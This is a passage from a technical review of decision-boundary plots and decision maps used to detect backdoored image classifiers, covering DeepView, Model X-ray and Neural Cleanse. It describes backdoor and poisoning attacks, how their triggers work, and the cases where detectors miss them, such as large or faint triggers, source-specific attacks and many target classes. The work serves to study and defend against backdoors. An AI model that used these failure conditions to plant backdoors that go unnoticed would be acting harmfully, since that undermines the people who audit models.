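Two ResNet-18s with 95.3% accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of the test images, even if they never misclassify the same image. They disagreed on 16.3% of the slice points. This figure can be higher because test accuracy constrains only the labels of photographs, and most points in a slice are not photographs. A slice from a suspect model should therefore be compared with slices from several clean models.

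The regions in a plot also depend on the model's architecture. In one plane, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers consistently had a region labelled "automobile" that convolutional networks lacked. If all the clean models in a comparison were convolutional, such a region might be mistaken for evidence of a backdoor.

Wrong labels can also break a decision-boundary plot into many small regions, even without a trigger. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random incorrect labels and trained ResNet-18s of different widths. Networks with barely enough capacity to fit the whole training set had fragmented slices. Much narrower networks and much wider ones, including the standard ResNet-18, had smooth slices. The wider networks had learned from the same wrong labels, so a smooth slice doesn't show that the training set was clean.

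### Projecting the data and inverting the projection

A slice through three images leaves out the thousands of others in the dataset. Decision maps try to show the whole dataset against a background of the classifier's labels. They use a *projection* P, which assigns each image a position on the page, and an *inverse projection* P⁻¹, which turns any position back into an image. Many different images could land on the same spot, so P has no true inverse and P⁻¹ is always an approximation.

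In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) build such a map by projecting the images, laying a fine grid over the page, using P⁻¹ to compute an image for each grid point, and running the network on those images. The colour of each point shows the label, and its intensity shows how certain the network is.

The projection is a version of UMAP, a method that tries to keep close neighbours close when it arranges data on a page. What counts as close depends on the distance it is given. DeepView divides the straight line between two images x and y into n equal steps, with points p₀ to pₙ, and adds up two kinds of change:

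d(x, y) ≈ Σ [(1 − λ) d_JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ ‖pᵢ₋₁ − pᵢ‖]

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, and d_JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number λ, which Schulz and colleagues set to 0.65, sets how much weight the pixels get. The sum runs along the whole line because comparing only the endpoints would miss any boundary in between. Two images in separate regions of the same class could have identical probabilities, but the line between them crosses another class, which adds to the distance.

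For the way back, DeepView takes a weighted average:

P⁻¹(y) = Σ cᵢ(y) θᵢ

The weights cᵢ(y) add up to 1 and are larger for images whose positions are near y. Each image has one vector θᵢ, and these vectors are fitted so that the position of each original image maps back to approximately that image.

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet with 91.7% accuracy. To check first whether images close together on the plot got the same label from the network, they predicted each image's label from its five nearest neighbours. The predictions were right for 96.3% of the images with DeepView and 18.3% with ordinary UMAP, which used only pixel distances. Guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time. The comparison shows that pixel distance is a poor guide to the network's labels, but DeepView's score is high partly because its distance already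 uses the network's outputs.

The test of the inverse is more informative. Schulz and colleagues fitted the inverse on 70% of the images. They then projected each image, inverted the result, and checked whether the network gave the reconstruction the same label as the original. The labels matched for 99.5% of the images used for fitting, but for only 83.3% of the remaining images. There were about 90 of these, so the standard error of the second figure is about 4 percentage points. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%.

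So about one in six of the unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images got a different label after reconstruction. This rate may understate the map's error, since those images probably land among similar ones. Many of the drawn boundaries run through the gaps between clusters, where there is no original image to compare with the reconstruction.

### Where the map distorts

Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, use a different pair of methods. They project the images with t-SNE, another technique that tries to preserve neighbourhoods, and train a neural network to turn positions back into images. Because one can differentiate this network, they can calculate how the image changes when the position on the page moves slightly:

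expansion at p = ‖∂P⁻¹/∂p‖

High expansion means neighbouring points on the page represent very different images. On the MNIST map, expansion was high near some boundaries, so the exact path of those boundaries on the page means little.

They also estimated how far each reconstructed image is from the true boundary in input space, using an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. These estimates often disagreed with the map. Some regions were far from any drawn boundary but close to a real one, and the network was highly confident there. Another view, which shows the distance to the nearest training image, revealed areas of the map where the network gives confident labels to images unlike any it was trained on.

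These additions warn the user about distortions but do not change the map. Wang and Telea (2024) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that the reconstructed images all lie on a two-dimensional surface in input space, a limit that correcting distances would not remove. The boundary on the map is the line where this surface cuts the real boundary, so a decision map is in effect a curved slice of input space.

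This is directly visible with a dataset of flower measurements that has only three dimensions. One of the classifiers tested, a decision tree, had two separate regions for the same class. Of the three methods used to map this same tree, only one showed both regions, because the surfaces of the other two missed the split.

For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many directions account for 95% of the variation among them. The count was about 53 for MNIST images. After projection and inversion, it was between 2 and 6 for the same images, depending on the method, and about 2 on average for the grid points that make up the maps. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) still describes this restriction to a surface as a limit of all earlier inverse projections. Its method lets the user pull the surface towards a chosen image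 to see different parts of input space in turn, but each view is again a surface.

### The poisoning case

Machado and colleagues also use their maps to study poisoning. They first trained a digit classifier on 5,000 MNIST examples. The map changed visibly when they added ten mislabelled examples in a region where the relevant class score changes quickly, but barely changed when they added 100 in a region where the score changes slowly.

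Machado and colleagues then used a version of CIFAR without duplicate images. They used a pretrained network to turn each image into a vector of 4,096 features, and trained a small classifier on 5,000 of these vectors. They picked positions near the boundaries on their map, converted them to feature vectors with P⁻¹, labelled them all as class 0 and retrained the classifier.

| Examples added | Change in overall accuracy | Change for class 0 | Largest loss in any class |
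|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (2% of the original set) | −1.3 points | −3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 250 (5%) | −2.2 points | +3.7 points | 5.8 points |

This is ordinary poisoning, with no trigger. The change for class 0 reverses direction between the two rows. Machado and colleagues suggest that some of the added examples resembled real members of the class and that training varies from run to run. If chance can move a class by several points, the other figures for single classes are uncertain too. Machado and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of mislabelled examples placed far from the boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show that placing them near a boundary caused the damage.

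They argue that a defender could catch the attack by plotting new training data on the map of the existing classifier. In their test, the added points all appeared close to boundaries, which looks suspicious. But the attacker had produced those points with the defender's own inverse projection, so they lay exactly on the surface the map shows. Poisoned photographs from another source would generally lie off that surface, and the map could show only the nearest image it can reconstruct for each one. The case shows that a map can reveal changes to the part of the space it covers, but it gives only weak evidence about changes elsewhere.

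### Why a scatter of features is not a boundary plot

Backdoor papers often contain a scatter plot made by applying t-SNE or UMAP to the features of a set of images, with one dot per image and one colour per class. The plot lacks the background that shows the boundary in a decision map, because nobody has run the classifier on the white space between the dots. Wang and Telea distinguish projections, which visualise sets, from decision maps, which visualise functions.

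The gap between two clusters does not have to contain a decision boundary. In the backdoored networks of He and colleagues, the altered images formed a separate cluster from the clean images of the target class, even though such a network gives both groups the same label. The gap shows that the network represents the two groups differently, which may help a defender.

Overlapping clusters can also mislead, because the network may still separate the classes well. In the CIFAR-10 test of Schulz and colleagues, ordinary UMAP mixed the classes so thoroughly that a point's neighbours hardly predicted its label, although the network classified more than 90% of images correctly. That plot used pixels, but a projection of features also has to reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. If the network's last step is linear, the boundary between two classes in feature space is flat, but neither t-SNE nor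 UMAP is designed to keep it flat in the plot. A line drawn by hand between two clusters therefore has no definite counterpart in the network.

### A backdoor that one plane hides and another shows

A classifier with three input features shows the effect of the plane exactly. Let an input be (a, b, t), where t is the strength of the trigger. The classifier gives label B if t is greater than 0.5. Otherwise, it gives label A if a is negative and B if it isn't. Clean inputs have t = 0, and the attacker's trigger sets t to 1. If the true class is A when a is negative and B when it isn't, clean accuracy is 100%, and so is the ASR from class A to class B. A sound classifier that ignores t would have the same clean accuracy and a baseline ASR of zero.

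The slice through the clean inputs (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) has arrows v₁ = (2, 0, 0) and v₂ = (1, 1, 0), which Gram–Schmidt turns into e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1, 0). Every point in the plane has the form (−1 + p, q, 0), so t is always 0. The picture therefore shows A on the left and B on the right, exactly as for the sound classifier, and extending the frame or refining the grid does not reveal the backdoor.

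If the third input is instead (−1, 0, 1), the triggered version of the first, the second axis becomes (0, 0, 1) and the points have the form (−1 + p, 0, q). Region A now ends at t = 0.5, and B fills everything above it. In a frame that extends a tenth beyond the inputs on each side, A fills a quarter of the plot, compared with half for the sound classifier.

| Inputs that define the plane | Points in the plane | What the slice shows |
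|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (a, b, 0) | No sign of the backdoor at any size |
| (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1) | (a, 0, t) | B covers the upper half, including inputs from class A |
| (−1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0.1) | (a, b, 0.1b) | No sign of the backdoor until b exceeds 5 |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) | (1, b, t) | B everywhere |

In the third row, one input contains a slight trace of the trigger, as a photograph might by accident. The plane tilts only slightly towards the backdoor, so the frame would have to be about five times as large to reach it. The plane in the last row contains a triggered input but does not show the backdoor, because all its points have a = 1 and would be classified as B even without the trigger. To show the backdoor, a plane has to include both the trigger and inputs from the source class.

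A decision map built from clean inputs is no better in this example. DeepView's θᵢ are combinations of the original inputs, which all have t = 0, so every reconstructed input also has t = 0. A trained inverse would probably also return values of t near 0, because its training data contains no others. Including triggered inputs in the data would let the surface reach them, and Schulz and colleagues included some when they used DeepView on a backdoored network.

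The same calculation applies to the single-pixel trigger that Gu and colleagues placed in the corner of MNIST images. That pixel is zero in clean digits, so it is zero everywhere on a plane through three of them, and the plane contains no triggered image. In photographs, the pixels in the trigger's position vary, but only two numbers can be adjusted on a plane, and even a 2 × 2 colour patch has 12 values to match.

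Whether a slice can show the response to the trigger therefore depends on the plane, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the plane that would show it. The toy classifier's backdoor has no effect on inputs with t = 0, but a trained network's backdoor doesn't have to be so limited. Training might also change the labels the network gives to trigger-free points between and around the photographs, where no test set checks them. Su and colleagues found that it does, and they base their detector on this finding.

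## What the plots show in backdoored classifiers

In 2019 Schulz and colleagues used DeepView to map a backdoored four-layer convolutional network. They had trained it on Fashion-MNIST after adding a small pattern and a false label to some images of one class. The network classified 90% of clean test images correctly. They conclude that the poisoning is hard to notice, although they give no accuracy for an unpoisoned network of the same design.

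Schulz and colleagues then mapped 600 test images, 20 of which contained the trigger. Most of the map looked as expected, with different kinds of shoe in one corner and an overlap between T-shirts and shirts. But some of the points labelled as trousers lay right next to the bags, even though the two look nothing alike. The researchers used the inverse projection to see what images belonged in each area. They got ordinary trousers in the main trouser area, but in the patch near the bags they got bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network labelled as trousers.

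DeepView's distance combines pixels and network outputs, which probably explains this position. A triggered bag gets the same label as the trousers, but its pixels are very different from theirs and, apart from a few, match those of a clean bag. The projection would therefore tend to place it at the edge of the trouser region, next to the bags.

The map showed the backdoor because it included the triggered images. A user who doesn't know the trigger has no such images, unless an attacker has already used it on inputs that the user kept. Even then, triggered images are unlikely to make up 3% of the total. At 90% accuracy, the network would misclassify about 58 of the 580 clean images, so a single triggered bag would be one misclassified point among dozens.

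### Planes through clean images only

*Model X-ray*, the detector that Su and colleagues built on slice plots, uses only the labels the model returns. It needs no triggered images and no access to the model's parameters or probabilities. The user makes a slice plot through three random clean images, with the frame extended by a factor of 5 and a grid of 100 by 100 points. Repeating this for 20 planes takes 60 clean images and 200,000 labels. Su and colleagues report that this took about 37 seconds per CIFAR-10 model on one graphics card.

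The paper doesn't explain exactly how the factor of 5 translates into a width. On the narrowest reading, the margin on each side grows from a tenth of the distance spanned by the images to half of it, which makes the frame twice as wide and twice as tall as the box around the three images. The triangle between the images fills at most half of that box, so it takes up at most an eighth of the plot. The abstract places the plotted boundaries "within the convex combination of three samples", which can't be right for the part of the plot outside the triangle.

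Many of those outer points have out-of-range pixel values, which is a practical problem because the first version of the paper proposes the method for models that users can reach only through an online interface. If the interface accepts only ordinary image files, the user has to clip the values, and the clipped points no longer lie on a plane.

Su and colleagues saw that in the plots of backdoored networks, the regions around the three clean images shrank and the target class filled much of the space around them. With some attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the target class took up 80% to 90% of the area, averaged over 20 planes.

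### An entropy score and an area score

Su and colleagues turn each of these changes into a number. Let pₘ be the share of the plot that gets label m. The first score is the Rényi entropy of these shares:

RE = (1/(1 − α)) log Σ pₘᵅ, with α = 10

The entropy is high when many classes share the plot and low when one class dominates it. If five classes have shares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the sum of their tenth powers is about 6.97 × 10⁻⁶, its natural logarithm is −11.87, and dividing by −9 gives an entropy of 1.32. If one class has 0.85 and three others have 0.05 each, the sum is 0.197, its logarithm is −1.63 and the entropy is 0.18.

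At order 10 the score depends almost entirely on the largest class, which contributes 85% of the sum even in the first example. The largest share always lies between e^(−RE) and e^(−0.9 RE). In the first version of the paper, Su and colleagues give an entropy of 1.081 for clean CIFAR-10 models, compared with 2.30 for ten equal shares. At that entropy, one class covers between 34% and 38% of a typical clean model's plot. Some dominance by a single class is therefore normal, so the degree of dominance is what matters.

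The second score, the area score, is the fraction of the plot covered by the regions around the three clean images. If those regions covered 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 of the plot in the first example, the area score would be 0.60. If each covered 0.05 in the second example, it would be 0.15.

When the three images come from different classes out of ten, one of them belongs to the target class in three planes out of ten. The region around that image could then cover 85% of the plot, and the area score would be 0.95, which would make the backdoored classifier look clean. Su and colleagues therefore leave out any region that covers at least half of the plot, which lowers the score in this case to 0.10.

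Once a user has decided that a model is backdoored, the label with the largest area in the plot is the best guess at the target class of an all-to-one attack. The presence of a largest area isn't itself evidence of a backdoor, since every plot has one.

### How well the scores separate the models

For each of four combinations of dataset and architecture, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean networks and 20 with each of seven backdoor attacks. Four of the attacks poison the data, altering 10% of the training set. These are BadNets; SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image; LF, which computes its trigger in the frequency domain; and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels. The other three interfere with the model more directly. TrojanNN computes a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, LIRA learns an invisible trigger by optimisation, and Blind changes the loss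 function.

The table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Each cell lists the result for the entropy score first, then the area score.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-10 |
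|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.995 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.956 / 1.000 |
| SSBA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.981 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.860 / 0.861 |
| LF | 0.812 / 0.763 | 0.942 / 0.972 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.835 / 0.956 |
| BPP | 0.762 / 0.747 | 1.000 / 0.982 | 0.832 / 0.900 | 0.913 / 0.976 |
| TrojanNN | 0.740 / 0.848 | 0.976 / 0.902 | 0.746 / 0.997 | 0.725 / 0.878 |
| LIRA | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.979 / 0.988 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
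| Blind | 0.919 / 0.885 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.819 / 0.977 | 0.863 / 0.935 |
| Average | 0.890 / 0.892 | 0.985 / 0.978 | 0.911 / 0.980 | 0.879 / 0.944 |

With 20 networks in each group, an AUROC of about 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, so small differences between cells could be due to chance.

The most impressive result is for BadNets on ImageNet-10. The backdoored vision transformers averaged 98.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 98.5% for the clean networks. That is a difference of about eight test images, too few to alarm an owner. But the backdoored networks gave clearly different labels to points away from the photographs, and the area score ranked every one of them as more suspicious than every clean network.

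The LIRA results are much less interesting, because any user who measured accuracy would have rejected these networks without drawing a plot. They scored close to 1 throughout, but their clean accuracy was 64.8% on CIFAR-10, 12.9% on GTSRB and 15.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.5%, 90.4% and 71.2% for clean networks. The Blind networks also lost between 8 and 15 points on these three datasets. Su and colleagues describe all the attacks as effective, which is true of their success rates, but these networks don't meet the requirement that a backdoored model behave normally on clean inputs. Excluding LIRA and Blind doesn't change the averages much, giving 0.862 and 0.872 on CIFAR-10.

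The plots do worst on LF, BPP and TrojanNN networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC is between 0.740 and 0.848. These backdoors had success rates of at least 96% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. In the first version of the paper, Su and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of these networks don't separate clearly from those of clean ones. The later version has the same figures but omits this statement.

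On the same three attacks, MM-BD did better than either score, with AUROCs of 0.882, 0.805 and 0.860. It looks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others, which requires access to the network's parameters. It did far worse on ImageNet-10, where its average AUROC was 0.207, so it usually rated clean transformers as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Model X-ray was more consistent across the four combinations and needed less access, but it wasn't the best detector for every attack.

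### More target classes, less poison and two exceptions

All of these attacks had a single target class. To test other arrangements, Su and colleagues planted BadNets backdoors with different numbers of source and target classes in CIFAR-10 networks, using ten networks for each arrangement.

| Source classes | Target classes | AUROC, entropy score | AUROC, area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
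| 5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.824 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.829 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.839 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.423 | 0.746 |

When every class has its own target, the entropy score is no better than guessing. The standard error at this sample size is about 0.1, so 0.423 is compatible with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The entropy falls only if one class takes over the plot, but here ten target classes share the area that the clean regions lose. The area score works better because the regions around the three clean images still shrink, whichever classes replace them.

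Detection also depends on the number of source classes. Su and colleagues call detection precise whenever there is one target class, but the entropy score reached only about 0.83 with one or two source classes. With so few, the network may learn a response that depends more on the rest of the picture and appears in fewer places on a plot.

Detection also improved when they raised the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 1% to 5%, 10% and 20%. They attributed the poor results at 1% to weaker attacks. That is plausible for some attacks, but their experiment can't distinguish a weak backdoor from a strong one that leaves a smaller mark on the plot. The distinction matters because Feng and colleagues report successful attacks with five poisoned images, whereas 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. These tests don't show whether a slice plot would reveal a backdoor made with so few.

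Two well-known attacks don't fit the pattern. One is WaNet, which uses a slight warp as its trigger and makes the regions around the clean images larger than in a clean network. Su and colleagues suggest that training on warped images makes the network more robust on clean ones. They say the area score can still distinguish WaNet networks, but a user would catch them only by also treating unusually high scores as suspicious, and this two-sided rule produces more false alarms for the same sensitivity.

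The other exception is Blended, an early attack that uses a faint overlay as its trigger. According to the first version of the paper, Blended "can bypass our detection", but the second version limits this claim to the entropy score. Neither version gives an AUROC for WaNet or Blended, and the averages in the table exclude both attacks. Those averages therefore don't show how well the detector performs overall for a defender who has to expect any attack.

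In smaller checks in the first version, Su and colleagues found that the target class still filled the surroundings after a clean-label attack and in BadNets models trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding random noise or adversarial perturbations to the three images broke up the boundaries slightly but had little effect on detection. These checks consist mostly of example plots, so they show that the pattern can occur in such cases, but not how often.

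### Why planes without the trigger reveal anything

In the toy classifier with inputs (a, b, t), a plane through three clean inputs showed no sign of the backdoor because the hidden response depended only on t. A trained network's hidden response is unlikely to depend only on the trigger. Training makes this response weak on clean photographs and strong on triggered ones, but does not determine how strong it is on inputs unlike either.

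A small change to the toy classifier shows what can happen. Suppose its trigger detector also responds slightly to b, so that the classifier gives label B if

a + 4 max(0, t + 0.2b − 0.5) > 0

and label A otherwise. Clean inputs have t = 0, a between −1 and 1, and b between 0 and 1. For them, the expression t + 0.2b − 0.5 is at most −0.3, so the detector adds nothing and clean accuracy is 100%. Setting t to 1 adds at least 2 to the score, so every clean input from class A turns into a B. In the plane where t is 0, the detector switches on when b exceeds 2.5, and beyond b = 3.75 it is strong enough to turn an input with a = −1 into a B.

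If the frame runs from −2 to 2 on both axes, B covers exactly half of the plot, as it would for a classifier without a backdoor. From −5 to 5 it covers 52.5%, and from −10 to 10 it covers 55.6%. The classifier's learned response to the trigger also affects inputs without the trigger, but only far from the data. In this example B can cover at most 60% of the plot. The much larger areas in real networks suggest that their detectors respond weakly to many things besides the trigger.

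A rough calculation shows why a wide frame might matter for images. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images typically differ by 0.3 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They are then 0.3 × √3072, or about 17 units, apart. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 27 colour values, and changing each by 0.5 moves an image by about 2.6 units. In a random plane, even the direction closest to the patch's has only about 2.6% of its length along the patch's direction. Moving as far in the patch's direction as the patch itself does would therefore take about 100 units within the plane, or six times the distance between the images. Planes through photographs aren't random and deep networks aren't linear, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it suggests that the region between the images contains little of the trigger's direction.

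Su and colleagues found some evidence for this on CIFAR-10, where they compared expansion factors of 3, 5 and 8. For the three difficult attacks, LF, BPP and TrojanNN, the anomaly appeared over a larger range, and a larger factor improved the entropy score. We would expect this if the target class takes over mainly at a distance. A narrow plot may therefore look normal even when a wider plot of the same plane would show the anomaly.

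*ProP* (2024), a detector that applies perturbations and examines the distribution of the model's outputs, provides separate evidence. For all five attacks tested, outputs from backdoored models were concentrated around the target class, while those from benign models were spread across the classes. *ProP* doesn't use slice plots, so the agreement suggests that the target class's dominance isn't limited to planes through three photographs. The paper reports 100% detection, though with an empirically set threshold.

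The concentration also depended on the size of the network. *ProP* gives each model a score that should be near zero if the model has a backdoor. For four networks backdoored with BadNets on German traffic signs, the score was 0.253 in the shallowest and fell to 0.066, 0.015 and 0.003 as depth increased. Small networks can therefore have a backdoor without showing much of this effect.

### Does a shortcut explain the plots?

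Su and colleagues offer a different, or at least stronger, explanation. They propose that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so a minor linear change to a clean image is enough to give it the target label. They say a clean model keeps the image's original label under much larger changes. They cite Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for the smallest change that moves images from other classes into a given class, and an earlier finding that triggered images lie further from the boundary than clean ones.

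Their plots fit this only partly. If a minor change were enough in the plotted directions, the target class should appear close to the three images, and a narrow frame should show it. That may be what happens with BadNets and SSBA. For LF, BPP and TrojanNN, the effect of the expansion factor suggests that the changes lie farther from the images. A shortcut can also exist in one direction but almost no others, and a random plane through clean images would then miss it. So the fact that an optimiser can find a small perturbation doesn't explain why twenty arbitrary planes look abnormal.

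The distance between triggered images and the boundary is an even less direct explanation. It implies that the target region is large around triggered images, but the planes don't contain any triggered images. The explanation therefore also has to assume that the same large region extends to the planes.

Su and colleagues suggest that the Blended attack doesn't create a shortcut because the model has redundant capacity. This could be true, but they infer the missing shortcut from the same plot it is supposed to explain. Testing the explanation would require measuring the smallest change that reaches the target class for each attack, without using the plots, and then checking whether the attacks that need the smallest changes also have the most abnormal plots.

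Class imbalance is a simpler possible explanation. Relabelling 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set as one class gives that class about 9,500 images and leaves each of the others with about 4,500. A network might give unfamiliar inputs the most common label simply because it is the most common. The target class would then fill the outer parts of the plot even if the network had not learned the trigger.

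Two results in the first version of the paper count against this. In the first, Su and colleagues trained clean models on unbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. With an imbalance factor of 100, the entropy was 0.987, compared with 1.081 for a balanced set, so the largest class grew only from roughly 36% to 39% of the plot. However, they used a training method designed for unbalanced data, which may have removed the bias in question. The second result, from a clean-label attack, is better evidence, though it consists of example plots for one dataset. The attack doesn't change the number of images with each label, and the target class still dominated.

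The most useful control would be a network trained on the same number of relabelled images without a trigger. If its plots looked normal, the trigger would be the likely cause of the anomaly. Su and colleagues don't report this control. On present evidence, clean planes most plausibly reveal the backdoor because the effect of a learned cue spills over into them. For some attacks, a shortcut close to the clean images may also contribute.

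### From a ranking to a verdict

AUROC measures how well a score ranks a collection of models, but a user with one suspect model needs a threshold. For each dataset, Su and colleagues use a small set of models to choose the threshold that best balances missed backdoors against false alarms. They then apply these thresholds to ready-made networks from the *BackdoorBench* collection.

| Dataset | Entropy threshold | Largest class at that entropy | Area threshold | Reported accuracy |
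|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 42–46% | 0.184 | 87.5% |
| GTSRB | 2.040 | 13–16% | 0.134 | 93.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.194 | 30–34% | 0.040 | 100% |

The third column, which follows from the bounds on the largest share, shows how much the meaning of "abnormal" depends on the dataset. A class that covers 30% of the plot would be unremarkable for a CIFAR-10 model and highly suspicious for a traffic-sign model. The method therefore assumes that the user knows what the model was trained on and has thresholds for that dataset.

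The accuracies were measured on very few models. There were seven attacks per dataset, and the percentages match 14, 15 and 16 correct verdicts out of 16. That could mean seven backdoored models and one clean one, each judged by both scores, though the paper doesn't give the count. Even if the 16 verdicts were independent, with 14 correct the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. The number of clean models is unknown and probably very small, so the test can't usefully estimate the false alarm rate.

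The clean models trained on balanced and unbalanced CIFAR-10 provide a rough check on the thresholds. Their area scores were 0.180, 0.165, 0.180 and 0.203. Three of the four are below the later version's threshold of 0.184, so those clean models would be wrongly classified as backdoored. All four would pass on the entropy score, since the lowest value is 0.987. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these models were trained with a special method that differs from the one behind the thresholds. But users usually don't know how a supplier trained a model, so a threshold that fails when the training method changes is of limited use to them.

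There seems to be no published replication or refutation of Model X-ray from 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an independent test is of a competing detector, MM-BD. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes the winning entries in the Rayan AI contest, where one task was to tell clean networks from backdoored ones using their parameters and a clean sample equal to 1% of the training data. The attacks could include stealthy triggers, poisoned examples with correct labels, and triggers specific to each image. MM-BD, which the winning method built on, was right about 60% of the time. In the tests by Su and colleagues, it had an average AUROC of 0.863 on CIFAR-10. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a detector that separates one research group's models fairly well can evidently struggle with another group's. It is unclear whether slice plots are more robust.

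Researchers have also used entropy to find unnatural concentration in other kinds of model. *EntropyScan* (2026) looks for backdoors in vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. It computes the entropy of visual attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a picture contributes. The first layer gave the best detection in 80 of 96 runs. Rényi entropy had an F1 score, which combines precision and the share of backdoors found, of 0.938, while a related measure called Tsallis entropy reached 0.984. Since *EntropyScan* measures attention inside the model and draws no decision regions, its success doesn't confirm that the areas in a slice plot are a reliable sign of a backdoor.

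## How close clean inputs lie to the target region

Slice plots don't reliably show how far a clean image is from the target class. To estimate this distance, one can search for a short path across the decision boundary and measure its length. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) builds a backdoor detector on this idea.

### A short route from every class

The trigger in an all-to-one attack may cover only a few pixels. In a network without a backdoor, a single pattern that caused every image to be classified as, say, a frog would usually have to cover much more of the image. Neural Cleanse therefore searches for the smallest such pattern for each class, then checks whether one is much smaller than the rest.

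The toy classifier with inputs (a, b, t) gives label B if t is greater than 0.5 and otherwise goes by the sign of a. If a lies between −1 and 1 on clean inputs, adding 1 to a would turn every clean A into a B. Adding slightly more than 0.5 to t has the same result, so the backdoor roughly halves the distance to its target label. Turning every clean B into an A still takes a change of just over 1.

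Let δ(k) be the size of the smallest pattern that sends all inputs to class k. If the attacker's trigger has size |T| and works on every input, then

δ(t) ≤ |T|

because the trigger is itself such a pattern. Wang and colleagues add that |T| should be far smaller than δ(k) for every other class k. The first claim follows from the definition of δ. The second is an assumption about triggers and networks, and it can be wrong.

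The search needs the network's parameters and some clean images, but no triggered ones. It adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + mΔ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. For each class k, the search minimises

Σ loss(f(T(x)), k) + λ Σ m

The first sum runs over the clean images and is small when the pattern makes the classifier assign them to class k. The second adds up the mask values, so a pattern that completely replaces 16 pixels has size 16. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images are assigned to class k.

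### The outlier test

Suppose the search on a ten-class network returns patterns of size 90, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105, 108, 110 and 20. The median is 98.5. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9.5, 11.5 and 78.5, and their own median is 6.5. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The anomaly index of the last class is then

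78.5 / (1.4826 × 6.5) ≈ 8.1

The cut-off is 2, so the test flags this class as a backdoor's target. The next most extreme size, 110, has an index of 1.2, and the test does not flag unusually large patterns anyway.

Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation because the outlier distorts both. It pulls the mean down to 92 and raises the standard deviation to 24.8, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. With ten values, none can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean.

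Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, one for digits, one for traffic signs and four for faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Wang and colleagues misread an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier. On a bell curve, 2.3% of values lie more than 2 standard deviations below the centre. If the sizes were independent, at least one of ten classes without a backdoor would fall below the cut-off about 21% of the time, and at least one of 43 traffic-sign classes would do so about 63% of the time.

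The test also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor in a backdoored network that recognises 1,283 people. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 29 would be flagged by chance, but the test flagged none in the clean version of the same network, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues consider these false alarms harmless because repairing the extra classes lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. That is reasonable if the user plans to repair the network anyway, but less so if they want to know which class an attacker chose.

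### Backdoors without a short common route

The test can miss a large trigger because its size is no longer an outlier. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, the test stopped working when the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits, while the test still caught a trigger covering 39% of a face image. Wang and colleagues note that people can see large triggers more easily, but the test measures size by adding up the mask values, so a faint trigger can also count as large. An overlay with α = 0.2 has a mask value of 0.2 at each of 1,024 pixels, for a total of 205, compared with 196 for a 14 × 14 square. The test could still catch the overlay if the search found a more compact pattern with the same effect.

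A source-specific attack, such as a sticker that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, does not give the other classes a short route to the target region, so the smallest pattern that works on all of them may have an ordinary size. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of source and target classes separately, and they found a single-pair backdoor in a digit network this way. On the network with 1,283 people, searching once per target class took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Searching every pair at the same speed would take about 278 days. They propose a divide-and-conquer search to reduce this time, but leave its evaluation for later.

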